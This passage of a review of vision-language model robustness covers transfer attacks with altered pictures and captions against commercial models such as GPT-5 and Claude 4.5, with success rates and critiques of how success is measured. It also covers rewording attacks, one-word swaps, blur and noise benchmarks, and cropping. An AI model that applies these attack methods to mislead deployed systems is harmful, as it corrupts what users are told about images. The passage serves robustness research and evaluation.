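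With the same three surrogates and 1,000 pictures, SAGA succeeded more often than M-Attack on all five commercial models that Kwak and colleagues tested. Its success rate was 52% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 36% for M-Attack, and 42% on GPT-5 mini, compared with 35%. SAGA also disturbs the picture less than M-Attack at the same limit of 16/255.

### Yes-or-no questions to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5

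Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, introduced SADCA, a method that alternates between editing the picture and editing its caption. The picture edits make the model match the picture less closely with its own captions and more closely with unrelated ones. The caption edit changes a word to weaken the match further. They computed the edits on ALBEF, an older open model that combines pictures and text.

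In the SADCA tests on commercial models, each model had to answer yes or no to a question about whether the picture showed what the altered caption described. The attack's success rate was 78.6% on GPT-5, 79.0% on Claude 4.5, 79.1% on GPT-4o mini and 52.1% on Gemini 2.0.

With unaltered pictures and captions, the same test already gave 23.9% for GPT-5, 21.8% for Claude 4.5, 15.0% for GPT-4o mini and 7.0% for Gemini 2.0. The edits therefore raised the rate by about 55 percentage points for GPT-5 and 57 for Claude 4.5.

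Some of that increase may come from the changed word. If an edit turns "a red mug beside a carton" into "a red vase beside a carton", the caption no longer matches even the original photograph, so "no" becomes the right answer. In Li and colleagues' tests of image and text retrieval, an attack on the text alone, computed on ALBEF, succeeded on average 25% of the time when other models looked for a picture's caption and 39% when they looked for a caption's picture. A standard attack on the picture alone succeeded 16% and 21% of the time. The results for commercial models don't separate the effects of the two kinds of edit.

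Li and colleagues got better evidence about SADCA's pictures from a captioning test, in which they gave the open model BLIP the altered pictures without the altered text. BLIP's CIDEr score fell from 133.3 to 50.3. The attack clearly transferred from ALBEF to another older model, but the result is little evidence about GPT-5 or Claude 4.5.

### What counts as success

The next table lists the 2026 results on commercial models. Brackets show the rate from the same test without an attack, if the study reports it.

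| Attack | Budget | Task | Success rate by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGHA-Attack | 16/255 | Chosen caption | GPT-4o 79%; Gemini 2.0 67%; Claude 3.5 26% |
| SAGA | 16/255 | Chosen caption | GPT-4.1 68%; Grok 4 Fast 59%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 52%; GPT-5 mini 42%; Gemini 3 Pro Preview 35% |
| GDA | 8/255 on average | Any wrong caption | GPT-5.4 81.7%; GPT-4o 80.0%; Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.8% |
| GDA | 8/255 on average | Questions about writing in pictures | GPT-4o 43.0% (19.4%); Gemini 2.0 Flash 38.0% (17.2%) |
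| SADCA | 8/255 and a changed word | Yes-or-no question about a caption | GPT-4o mini 79.1% (15.0%); Claude 4.5 79.0% (21.8%); GPT-5 78.6% (23.9%); Gemini 2.0 52.1% (7.0%) |

These rates can't be ranked because the studies use different tests of success, and results can vary widely with the test. The M-Attack paper reports that one version of the attack had an 85% success rate on GPT-4o, but three keyword-matching rates of 70%, 43% and 14%. On Gemini 2.0, the corresponding figures were 76% for success and 65%, 46% and 5% for keyword matching. A reply can evidently resemble the target enough to count as a success while missing most of its details.

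Other studies use a language model as the judge, but their criteria for success differ. In the SAGA tests, a small open language model scored the similarity between each caption and the target text, and a score above 0.5 counted as success. In the GDA tests, the judge received the original picture and the new caption, and the attack succeeded if the judge rejected the caption as a reasonable description. A caption could leave out some objects and still count as reasonable.

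Suppose an attack on the mug photograph is meant to produce the caption "a red bus on a city street", and the model writes "a vehicle parked outside". GDA's judge would almost certainly count this as a success, because the photograph shows no vehicle. A judge that scores similarity to the target might accept or reject it. A strict keyword test would reject it, because neither "bus" nor "street" appears. If the model instead wrote "some objects on a table", which is vague but true, all three tests should count the attack as a failure.

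Zhang and colleagues tested the consistency of this kind of judge by giving 100 attacked captions to four commercial models. All four gave the same verdict on 82 captions, and pairs of models agreed on about 90% on average. They don't claim this shows that the judges agree with people. Their captioning results also don't report how often the judge rejects captions of unaltered pictures.

Reported success rates vary widely even for the same attack. M-Attack's own paper claims over 90% against its main GPT targets. In Wang and colleagues' test at 16/255, the attack misled GPT-4o on 87% of pictures but produced the target output on only 47%. Kwak and colleagues measured 57% on GPT-4.1 with their similarity threshold. Differences in the pictures, model versions and judge may each explain some of the variation.

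Comparisons within one study are safer, and they don't show newer models becoming steadily more resistant. SAGA succeeded less often on GPT-5 mini than on GPT-4.1, and less often on Gemini 3 Pro Preview than on Gemini 2.5 Flash. GDA did about equally well on GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. It may have become harder to force a chosen caption but no harder to cause some error, although these models also differ in size and design. GPT-5.4 is the newest commercial model in these tests, but OpenAI had released a newer one by late 2026.

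### Whether a change of 16/255 is visible

Papers on transfer attacks often call their perturbations imperceptible. A budget of 16/255 allows each colour value to change by up to about 6% of its full range, and is four times the larger of the two budgets Schlarmann and Hein tested.

Wang and colleagues report two measures of image quality. Peak signal-to-noise ratio was 33.7 for SGHA-Attack at 8/255 and 28.7 at 16/255, which correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 5.3 and 9.3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 for identical pictures. It fell from 0.89 at 8/255 to 0.75 at 16/255. Another attack in the comparison, which redraws the picture with an image generator, had an SSIM of 0.69, and Wang and colleagues call its distortions severe.

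SAGA scored 0.78 on SSIM at 16/255, compared with 0.74 for M-Attack, because it uses less of the permitted change. Its root-mean-square change was still about 8.4 steps. These scores help compare attacks, but they don't establish whether a person would notice the change. Noise is easier to see on a plain wall than in leaves, and a viewer who has never seen the original may mistake the noise for poor compression. A better test would be to show people single pictures and ask whether each looked altered.

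Without such a test, it is safer to call changes of 16/255 small than imperceptible. This weakens the evidence that attackers can control captions with hidden changes, since SGHA-Attack's targeted success on GPT-4o fell from 79% to 20% at the smaller budget. In one published example, the attack was meant to make Claude 3.5 report a cat between a window and blinds. Claude 3.5 did report a cat near a window, but also called the picture "stylized or glitchy" and described a distorted, almost three-dimensional effect.

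## Rewording the question or the caption

A VQA model can give a wrong answer about an unaltered photograph just because the user phrased the question differently. This can happen without an attacker, since people ask for the same thing in different words. But a reworded question may also ask for something slightly different, in which case a different answer may be correct. Tests that reword questions therefore have to make sure the meaning stayed the same, which is harder than limiting each pixel's change to 8/255.

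### Four ways to ask one question

In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) built the VQA-Rephrasings dataset to measure how rewording a question affects a model's answer. They took one question for each of 40,504 photographs and had people write three new versions of it. The writers knew the correct answer and had to keep it the same. In a second round, annotators rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 new versions for bad grammar or a changed intent, and writers replaced them.

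One of the original questions was "Is it safe to turn left?" The new versions included "Can one safely turn left?" and "Would it be safe to turn left?" Pythia, a model whose ensemble version won the 2018 VQA challenge, answered "yes" to two of the four wordings and "no" to the other two.

The consensus score measures how often a model gets several wordings right together. For a chosen number k, it takes every possible set of k wordings of a question and gives the share of sets in which all the answers are correct. An answer counts as correct if at least one of the ten people who answered the original question gave it. If only one of "yes" and "no" counts as correct here, Pythia got two wordings right, whichever it is:

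| k | Possible sets | Sets with every answer correct | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Across the whole dataset, Pythia answered all four wordings correctly for 39.5% of questions, and MUTAN, an older model, did so for 32.8%. MUTAN's ordinary VQA accuracy fell by about a fifth, from 59.1% on the original questions to 46.9% on the reworded ones.

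MUTAN's consensus score for single wordings was 56.7%. The score for all four wordings would also be 56.7% if wording made no difference, and about 10% if success on one wording were unrelated to success on the others. The actual figure lies between the two and implies that about 42% of MUTAN's correct answers were to questions it got wrong in at least one other wording. These calculations are approximate because MUTAN's published scores for two, three and four wordings are not quite consistent with each other under the score's definition, so at least one must be slightly wrong.

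Some of the loss may come from changes in meaning that the annotators let through. One new version of "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" was "Are there more yachts or fishing boats?", but a harbour built for yachts may still hold more fishing boats on a given day. Open questions can also have more than one correct answer. Pythia answered four versions of "What is in the basket?" with banana, remote, paper and pizza, and the basket may hold more than one of these. The question about turning left is better evidence, because its versions mean the same thing and "yes" contradicts "no".

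### Rules that change many answers

People can write only so many new versions by hand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, automated the search for simple replacements that keep a question's meaning but often change the model's answer. The search needs only the model's outputs:

1. Translate a question such as "What color is the tray?" into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces many paraphrases.
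2. Score each paraphrase by dividing its probability under the translation models by the probability of getting the original question back, with a maximum of 1. Discard any paraphrase that scores below 0.0008, a threshold based on crowd workers' judgments of meaning.
3. Put the remaining paraphrases to the VQA model and keep those that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Here, "What colour is the tray?" changed the answer from pink to green.
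4. Turn each difference into candidate rules, such as "replace *color* with *colour*". Some rules use word classes, such as "replace *What* with *Which* before a noun".
5. Drop a rule unless at least 90% of the questions it produces should keep their meaning, according to the score. Replacing every "What" with "Which" fails this test because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?"
6. Choose a small set of rules that change many answers and overlap little, and have a person check them.

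Ribeiro and colleagues tested a VQA model that picks one of four answers. The last column gives the share of all correctly answered questions that each rule turned into errors:

| Rule | Example after the change | Answer before and after | Errors caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract "What has", "Who is" | What's been cut? | Cake, then pizza | 3.3% |
| "What" to "Which" before a noun | Which color is the jet? | Gray, then white | 3.9% |
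| "color" to "colour" | What colour is the tray? | Pink, then green | 2.2% |
| Contract "Where is", "How is" | Where's the jet? | Sky, then airport | 2.1% |

These shares understate the risk for questions that a rule applies to. Most questions don't contain the word "color", so among the correctly answered questions that do, changing it to "colour" made the model fail much more than 2.2% of the time. The failures seem to come from gaps in the training data. No training question began with "Which", and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the data mostly used American spelling.

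The last step, the human check, is important because the automatic filter lets through many rules that change a question's meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to review 20 rules for the VQA model, all of which had passed the filter. On average, they accepted only 8.7 as preserving the meaning. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?" and changed the answer from lights to the television. The first question probably asks what is switched on, so we learn little about the model from the new answer.

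The accepted rules still turned 14.2% of correct answers into errors, compared with only 3.0% for rules that the same people wrote themselves with immediate feedback from the model.

### Training on more wordings

One remedy is to add reworded questions to the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the four rules in the table to the training questions and retrained the model. The error rate on questions changed by those rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. The error rate on ordinary questions rose from 44.4% to 45.7%, within the normal variation between training runs. The test used the same four rules as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more robust to other rewordings.

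Shah and colleagues trained VQA models alongside a second network that writes a new question from the picture and the predicted answer. The VQA model must also answer the new question correctly. For BUTD, which won the 2017 VQA challenge, this training raised the share of questions answered correctly in all four wordings from 34.5% to 42.6%. Accuracy on the rewordings rose by only 1.4 percentage points, so most of the gain came from getting the same questions right more consistently.

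This training also depends on the rewordings keeping the original meaning. BUTD's validation accuracy fell from 65.1% to 60.8% when it trained on every generated question, because many of them weren't valid rewordings. Filtering out the invalid ones raised it to 65.5%. A later method, *Contrast and Classify* (2021), trains the model to give similar internal vectors to rewordings of the same question. It improved the consensus score by 1.63% over a stronger baseline.

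All these models learned to read questions from fairly small sets of training questions. The language model in a current VLM has been trained on many examples of both spellings of "colour", so the VLM is unlikely to make that particular error. We can't tell from 2018 and 2019 scores whether its answers still depend on less trivial differences in wording.

### Swapping a single word

An attacker can search for the one replacement that most harms a model's answer to a particular question. Yu and Rieser (2022) tried this in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* on ten visual dialogue models, which answer a series of questions about a picture. Most of the models also use the earlier questions and answers. For each new question, the model ranks 100 candidate answers.

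The attack deletes words one at a time to find which ones most affect the model's prediction, then tries similar words in their place until the top answer is wrong. Yu and Rieser used two existing tools to find replacements. TextFooler compares word vectors, and BertAttack uses a language model to predict which words would fit the sentence.

TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a model that used only the picture and the question from 46.6% to 36.1%. It reduced the accuracy of a related model that also used the dialogue history from 50.0% to 43.1%. Yu and Rieser conclude that history makes models more robust. These two results support this, but another of the ten models used no history and lost slightly less of its accuracy than the model with history, so other design choices matter too.

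In relative terms, TextFooler reduced the models' accuracy by 12% to 23%, while MUTAN's accuracy fell by about 21% on rewordings that were not chosen to fool it. The tasks and models differ, and short questions also limit what a one-word attack can do. The average question had 6.2 words, and in some, such as "Is it sunny?", the attack was allowed to replace only one word.

The accuracy figures also count some harmless changes as errors. If the top answer changes from "No pets or people" to "No", the model no longer ranks the reference answer first, but the two answers mean much the same thing. A second measure credits each candidate answer according to how relevant people judged it to be. On this measure, the model without history lost 12% instead of 23%.

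Some replacements changed singular to plural or altered the spelling instead of using a synonym, and the required similarity between the old and new sentence vectors was only 0.5. Human evaluators could identify attacks from the text and the picture. This weakens the claim that such errors would also arise in ordinary use.

### Adding related questions

Another group of tests leaves the question intact and adds others after it. In *A Novel Framework for Robustness Analysis of Visual QA Models* (Huang, Dao-Duc and colleagues, 2017), the extra questions come from a pool of 186,027 questions in the VQA dataset. To rank them by similarity, the method represents each question as a vector and solves

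min over x: ½‖Ax − b‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁

Here b is the vector of the user's question, and the columns of A are the vectors of the questions in the pool. The solution x contains the weights that rebuild the user's question as a mixture of the others. The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the questions with the largest weights rank first. For "How old is the car?", the top three were "How old is the truck?", "How old is this car?" and "How old is the vehicle?"

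Huang and colleagues added three questions at a time, starting with ranks 1 to 3 and ending with ranks 19 to 21. They ran the test once with the general pool and once with a pool of yes-or-no questions. Three of their six models show the range of accuracy:

| Model | No added questions | General, ranks 1–3 | General, ranks 19–21 | Yes-or-no, ranks 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM Q+I | 58.0% | 44.5% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
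| HieCoAtt (VGG19) | 60.5% | 54.6% | 48.9% | 54.5% |
| MUTAN with attention | 66.0% | 56.9% | 52.5% | 53.8% |

HieCoAtt, which applies attention to both the question and the picture, lost the least accuracy in the general test. LSTM Q+I, a simple early model without attention, lost the most. On questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no, LSTM Q+I's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 29.2% with general questions added and to 20.5% with yes-or-no questions added. The added questions probably shifted the type of answer the model favored, much as the language prior did in the attacks on MCB and N2NMN.

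This method has a basic flaw as a test of rewording because it adds questions to the original. "How old is the car? How old is the truck?" is two questions, and one answer can't be right for both if the ages differ. A longer version of the study, *Assessing the Robustness of Visual Question Answering* (Huang, Alfadly and colleagues, 2019), argues that people tend to give the same answer when someone adds very similar questions, but acknowledges that less similar ones would mislead a person. The results therefore measure how well a model picks out the first question from a confusing prompt, which is useful but different from handling a reworded question.

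### True and false changes to a caption

Caption edits test models that compare a sentence with a picture. In 2017, Shekhar and colleagues introduced FOIL, which replaces one word in a correct caption with a related but wrong one. For example, "a red mug beside a milk carton" might become "a red bowl beside a milk carton". The model has to decide whether the caption fits the picture, and models at the time often accepted the false caption.

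This failure is the reverse of the one in VQA-Rephrasings. The new word changes the meaning, so the model's judgment should change too. Measuring consistency under rewording without also testing real changes in meaning would reward models for paying little attention to words.

Ramshetty and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite case with cross-modal attribute insertions, which add details visible in the picture. The mug caption might become "a shiny red mug beside a white milk carton". The added words made models worse at retrieving the matching picture and at judging whether a sentence followed from the picture, even though a caption with accurate details still fits the picture and should make it easier to find.

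Such a test is fair only if the added details are correct. If a detail is doubtful, like the "old" bowl strainer in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, a model may be right to lower its match score.

### Editing the picture and the words together

Some attacks give the model both an altered picture and an altered question, whereas CroPA gives it only an altered picture. In *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) compute both edits on a surrogate model and then test them on other models.

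They first train the surrogate to turn a picture and a question into one joint vector that lies close to the vector of the correct answer. The attack then solves

min over δ and q′: cos( E(x + δ, q′), A(a) )

E is the surrogate, x the picture, δ the pixel perturbation, q′ the altered question, and A(a) the vector of the correct answer. For the mug photograph and the question "What colour is the mug?", the attack moves the joint vector away from the vector for the correct answer, "red".

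The framework perturbs pixels by ordinary projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255. Words need a different method because an attacker can't move "mug" a small step towards "cup". For each position in the question, the framework assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent and then draws a question from them. Two penalties discourage clumsy sentences and changes of meaning.

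The main test used 1,000 VQA samples that every target model had answered correctly:

| Attack | Edits | ViLT | BLIP | GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA, the best picture attack | Picture | 65.2% | 25.0% | – |
| BertAttack, the best text attack | Question | 17.2% | 21.0% | – |
| Co-Attack | Both | 35.1% | 14.2% | 51.2% |
| VLAttack | Both | 78.1% | 48.8% | 78.8% |
| Coordinated attack | Both | 94.3% | 91.0% | 80.4% |

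The coordinated attack had the highest success rate on all three models, but Ramesh Babu and colleagues compare it only with other researchers' attacks on a single input. They don't report how well their own picture edit or question edit works alone, so the gain could come from a better surrogate or a better search. Co-Attack also edits both inputs, yet it did worse than the best picture attack on ViLT and BLIP, so editing both evidently doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

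If the best picture attack and the best text attack worked independently, combining them would succeed roughly 71% of the time on ViLT and 41% on BLIP. VLAttack and the coordinated attack both exceed these rates, which would fit a real benefit from combining the edits, although the methods differ too much to prove it. The 91% on BLIP needs particular caution because the paper's description of that target fits InstructBLIP, a different model. The older attacks may therefore not have been tested on the same model.

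The altered questions may also differ in meaning from the originals. The search is penalized for changing the meaning but can still do so if the gain is large enough, and the study includes no human check. If the attack turned "What colour is the mug?" into "What colour is the carton?", the answer "white" would count as a success even if the carton was white.

Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, argue that attacking only the picture or only the text makes models look more robust than they are, because such attacks don't target the step that combines the two. Their preliminary test gives this only limited support. On 100 VQA samples, projected gradient descent on the picture alone fooled Pythia nearly every time. Covering selected parts of the picture by hand, about 7% of it on average, fooled Pythia half the time, but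 this can also hide what the question asks about.

The SADCA test on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 doesn't separate the two kinds of edit either. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would run one attack three times on the same samples, editing only the picture, then only the question, then both. They would also ask people whether each edited question still had the original answer.

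## Blur, noise and cropping in benchmark tests

Camera shake blurs photographs, apps compress them, and people crop them, usually without meaning to fool a model. To measure how such changes affect a model, researchers apply standard edits to test images and compare its scores before and after. They don't tune the edits to the model, so the scores measure how well it handles ordinary damage but not its worst-case performance.

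### The first large benchmark

Qiu and colleagues applied 17 image edits and 16 text edits to 12 models across five tasks: captioning, retrieval (matching pictures with captions), generating images from text, and two tests of whether a statement fits a picture or a pair of pictures. They did not test VQA. Their MultiModal Impact score (MMI) is the drop in a model's score as a share of its clean score. A lower MMI means a more robust model, but a model that does badly on clean pictures can still get a low MMI. The next table gives these drops for BLIP on COCO photographs. The retrieval score is the sum of six percentages, so its maximum is 600. The percentages measure how often the right match ranks in the top one, five and ten, both from picture to caption and from caption to picture.

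| Image edit | Caption CIDEr | Loss | Retrieval score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.3 | – | 516.6 | – |
| Zoom blur | 45.9 | 66% | 291.6 | 44% |
| Pixelation | 68.6 | 49% | 404.7 | 22% |
| Motion blur | 84.2 | 37% | 451.7 | 13% |
| Gaussian noise | 100.5 | 25% | 471.9 | 9% |
| JPEG compression | 121.8 | 9% | 499.6 | 3% |
| Glass blur | 128.1 | 4% | 507.2 | 2% |

Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving rapidly towards its subject, reduced performance the most on both tasks. BLIP described a tabby kitten as a woman in one edited version of a photograph and as a dog in another.

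The percentages depend heavily on the measure. Under zoom blur, the same BLIP captions lost 66% on CIDEr but only 45% on METEOR. Retrieval losses are smaller partly because the right picture only has to rank above the others, so a model can miss many details and still find it.

The published averages for captioning also contain an error. Qiu and colleagues report an average CIDEr loss of 30.1% for BLIP and 25.0% for GRIT, another captioning model, but averaging their scores for the 17 separate edits gives losses of 26% and 21%. Dividing the sum of the 17 scores by 18 instead of 17 reproduces the published figures. The error makes later models look more robust relative to BLIP and GRIT than they are. On ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, BLIP's published loss is 16.8%, but the correct divisor gives 11.9%, close to LLaVA's published 11.2%.

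### How blur removes detail

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. For example, where a white line one pixel wide crosses a black background, a row of pixels might have the values 0, 0, 255, 0, 0. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours changes the row to 0, 85, 85, 85, 0, so the line is three times as wide and a third as bright. A white bar 12 pixels wide hardly changes, because ten of its pixels stay at 255 and the two at its edges drop to 170.

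Printed letters consist of thin strokes separated by narrow gaps. If strokes and gaps are each one pixel wide, with strokes at 255 and gaps at 0, a row of pixels across them has the values 255, 0, 255, 0, 255. The same averaging changes the strokes to 85 and the gaps to 170, so the gaps end up brighter than the strokes. In the mug photograph, the date on the carton becomes unreadable long before the mug becomes unrecognizable. A caption that names only the large objects can therefore stay correct even when blur makes every question about the date unanswerable.

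Zoom blur averages copies of the picture at different enlargements. In the strongest version that Qiu and colleagues used, the largest copy is 1.33 times the original size, so a point 100 pixels from the centre smears across about 33 pixels. Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, swaps pixels at most four pixels apart. This disturbs fine texture but leaves larger shapes in place, which probably explains why it did so little harm to BLIP's captions. It did less harm than zoom blur even though, at the strongest settings, it changed the pictures slightly more as measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which was 0.32 for glass blur and 0.36 for zoom blur.

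Malik and colleagues applied glass blur at five strengths to one picture and captioned the results using LLaVA with the FARE encoder. At the first level, the caption was "A table with a vase of flowers on it". The flowers disappeared from the caption at the second level and the table at the third. At the fifth level, the caption was "A window with a reflection of a person". This is only one picture, but the last caption is a worse error than the missing flowers because a reader can't tell from it how little the model recognized.

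The resolution at which a model processes a picture may also matter. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that encoders with a fixed input size lose fine detail more easily, while models that split a picture into tiles at several scales may partly compensate for this loss. It notes that these models also differ in size and numerical precision.

### Random damage to text

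Random changes to text can harm models too, and typing errors usually do more harm than rewriting a whole sentence. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard reduced BLIP's COCO retrieval score by 17%, while rewriting captions in a formal style reduced it by less than 1%. A misspelling such as "bowk" for "bowl" probably breaks a familiar word into fragments that rarely occurred together in training, whereas the formal captions still consist of ordinary words.

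Ten volunteers each checked 5,000 of the edited pairs and judged that 99% of the pictures and captions still belonged together. This rules out gross mismatches but not errors of detail, since a caption can fit a picture in general and still get a colour wrong.

Qiu and colleagues concluded that models are more sensitive to image edits than to text edits. But Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, concluded that models are more sensitive to text edits. They used 96 image edits and 87 text edits, counting each severity level separately. They tested models that combined a CLIP encoder with a small language model, using 11 methods to adapt them to particular tasks. Some methods retrained all the weights, while others trained only small added layers called adapters.

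They report relative robustness, which is the score after an edit divided by the clean score, or 1 − MMI. At the highest severity, the results for two of the methods were:

| Method | VQA, image edits | VQA, text edits | Captioning, image edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining all weights | 84.9% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| One adapter for all tasks | 85.8% | 77.6% | 68.7% |

The different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A caption in a retrieval test usually mentions several things, so the other words can make up for a misspelt one, whereas a question may depend on a single word. Some of the text edits also delete nouns, leaving unanswerable questions such as "What colour is the?" The study filters its edited sentences with the same automatic similarity check as Qiu and colleagues, but the check may not remove all of these. Even in the earlier study, the CLIP model without task-specific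 training lost slightly more performance from text edits than from image edits.

More training data for a task did not reliably make the models more robust, and in many cases relative robustness fell as the data grew. Damaging both the picture and the question generally did more harm than damaging either alone.

### How much the picture contributes

In these figures, VQA seems to withstand image damage better than captioning does, perhaps partly because many questions are easy to guess without looking. When Chen, Gu and colleagues replaced each test picture with a blank white one, the adapted models still kept more than half of their clean accuracy on VQA.

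The fully retrained model answered 66.8% of VQA questions correctly on clean pictures and about 57% after image edits, a loss of ten percentage points that left it with 85% of its original accuracy. If it could still answer at least 33% of the questions with a blank picture, the real picture had added at most 33 points, and the edits removed roughly 30% of that gain. In captioning, where there is no question to guess from, the loss was 32%. Much of VQA's apparent advantage over captioning therefore comes from questions that the model can answer without the picture.

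Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, build this correction into their score:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy after the edit) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with no picture)

A value of 100% means that the edited picture is no more useful than no picture. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 90.2% of the questions in MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures, and 42.0% without the pictures. The most harmful edit reduced its accuracy to 60.0%. This is a loss of 33% by Qiu and colleagues' formula, but a loss of 63% of the accuracy that the pictures had added.

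The correction is unreliable when a test hardly needs pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test with 532 questions in the sample, pictures raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B by only 7.1 points, or about 38 questions. After the edits, its average accuracy was slightly higher than on clean pictures, a difference that a few lucky guesses could easily produce.

### Tests on current models

In 2024, *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* reported accuracy losses of 6% to 24% from image edits. The most harmful edits were zoom blur and shot noise, which imitates the grain of pictures taken in low light. LLaVA-13B was the most accurate model, but ViLT, an older one, lost the smallest share of its accuracy.

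Newer models tolerate most mild edits better than older ones. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families and based their main comparison on nine of them. They used 49 edits, most at three levels of severity, for 133 settings in all. On MMBench, between 64% and 90% of the mild edits, depending on the model, lowered the score by no more than one percentage point. Strongly darkening the images reduced scores by 1.6 points on average. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) likewise describes VLMs as fairly robust to many common flaws, presumably because their training images contain so many examples of such flaws.

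A few edits still did serious damage. Every model in the main comparison lost between 26 and 34 points on its worst setting. On average, the strongest version of an edit that resamples the picture removed 66% of the picture's contribution, and a strong elastic distortion, which stretches small areas, removed 54%. Strong zoom blur removed 25%. Saxena and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that such edits disturb the patches the encoder learned to recognise, while darkening a picture leaves shapes in place.

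Glass blur was among the mildest edits in the 2022 benchmark, but in Saxena and colleagues' tests its weakest version lowered scores by 8.1 points, more than either of the two stronger versions did. They take this as evidence that visible severity is a poor guide to difficulty. Alternatively, their three settings may not be ordered by the kind of distortion that affects models. The two benchmarks also use different settings, models and tasks, so the results don't show that models have become more sensitive to glass blur.

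Some of the other losses may not be errors. Turning a picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, mirroring it by 6.9 and inverting its colours by 10.1. But mirroring swaps left and right, and inversion changes the colour of a red mug. The test keeps the original answer, so a model that correctly describes the edited picture loses points.

There is less evidence on commercial models. *Losing the Plot* (2025) tested three of them on damaged charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on clean charts, at 88%, and performed well under JPEG compression. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 45% under strong motion blur and 51% under strong defocus blur. Charts depend on small print and thin lines, so blur should affect them more than most photographs. All three models now have successors, and these results don't show how well those would perform.

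### A crop that keeps the evidence

If a crop leaves everything a question depends on, the right answer stays the same. The model's input still changes in three ways.

First, cropping changes the scale of objects. Suppose a model resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and the mug fills a square of 56 by 56, or 16 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If the photograph is cropped to half its width and height before resizing, the mug doubles in width and height and covers 64 patches. This can help a model read print. If the original photograph is 2,240 pixels wide, resizing it to 224 shrinks a letter from 40 pixels high to 4. If it is first cropped to a quarter of its width, the same letter is 16 pixels high after resizing.

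Second, cropping changes which part of the scene each patch contains. Cutting seven pixels from the left edge, without resizing, moves every vertical patch boundary to the middle of an old patch. A letter that fit within one patch may now be split across two.

Third, the crop removes context. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) points out that a number needs its unit and a mark on a chart needs its axis. A tight crop around "250" on the milk carton keeps the digits but may lose the "ml".

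*Look Where It Counts* comes closest to isolating the effect. The 2026 study compared several crops on Qwen3-VL-8B with questions about details such as an object's attributes:

| Crop | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.4% |
| Random | 71.4% |
| Centre | 68.7% |
| Region chosen by the study's method | 85.2% |
| Region that the method ranked lowest | 67.8% |

Enlarging a useful region therefore helped a great deal, while enlarging an arbitrary one made little difference. On questions about the relative position of objects, the chosen crop gave 80.3%, compared with 72.4% for a crop fitted tightly to the relevant objects. The study's explanation for the lower score is that the tight crop removed the surrounding scene.

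This evidence is of limited relevance to someone who uploads only a cropped photograph. The model apparently received the whole picture along with the crop, since a random crop alone would often have cut out the answer and lowered accuracy much more.

An extra crop can mislead a model that still has the full image. In an example from *LookWise* (2026), a model correctly answered "speeding" when asked what a street sign prohibited. After it also received a close-up of the words "SLOW DOWN!", it answered "slow down". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models that chose tighter crops did not reason more accurately.

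Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Saxena and colleagues tested cropping, so there is much less evidence on it than on blur or noise.

### A crop that removes the evidence

If a crop cuts off the carton, the question "What is the date on the carton?" can't be answered from the picture, and the model should say so. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) applies this principle when checking edited pictures, requiring that the question become unanswerable if the edit hides the evidence and that the original answer still hold if the edit is elsewhere.

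Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, built a dataset of 10,000 examples to test whether models recognise unanswerable questions. They started with ordinary VQA questions, left out those with yes-or-no answers, and changed either the question or the picture in one of five ways:

- They replaced a noun in the question with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel".
- They negated the question.
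- They swapped the picture for a similar one without the relevant objects.
- They covered an object named in the question or answer with a black mask.
- They covered such an object with another part of the same picture.

More than 4,000 crowd workers took part, and at least three judged each example. Their judgments were necessary because an edit doesn't always have the intended effect. Masking made questions unanswerable more often than the other four changes did, but some questions remained answerable after it. Among all the examples that workers still considered answerable, only 35.7% kept their original answer. For another 43.6%, the workers chose the answer that BLIP gave after the edit. Scoring replies against the original answers would have marked many correct ones as wrong.

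BLIP often answered with confidence even when people found the question unclear. Guo and colleagues also found that larger models, including GPT-4V, did poorly without examples of the task, and that giving them examples helped.

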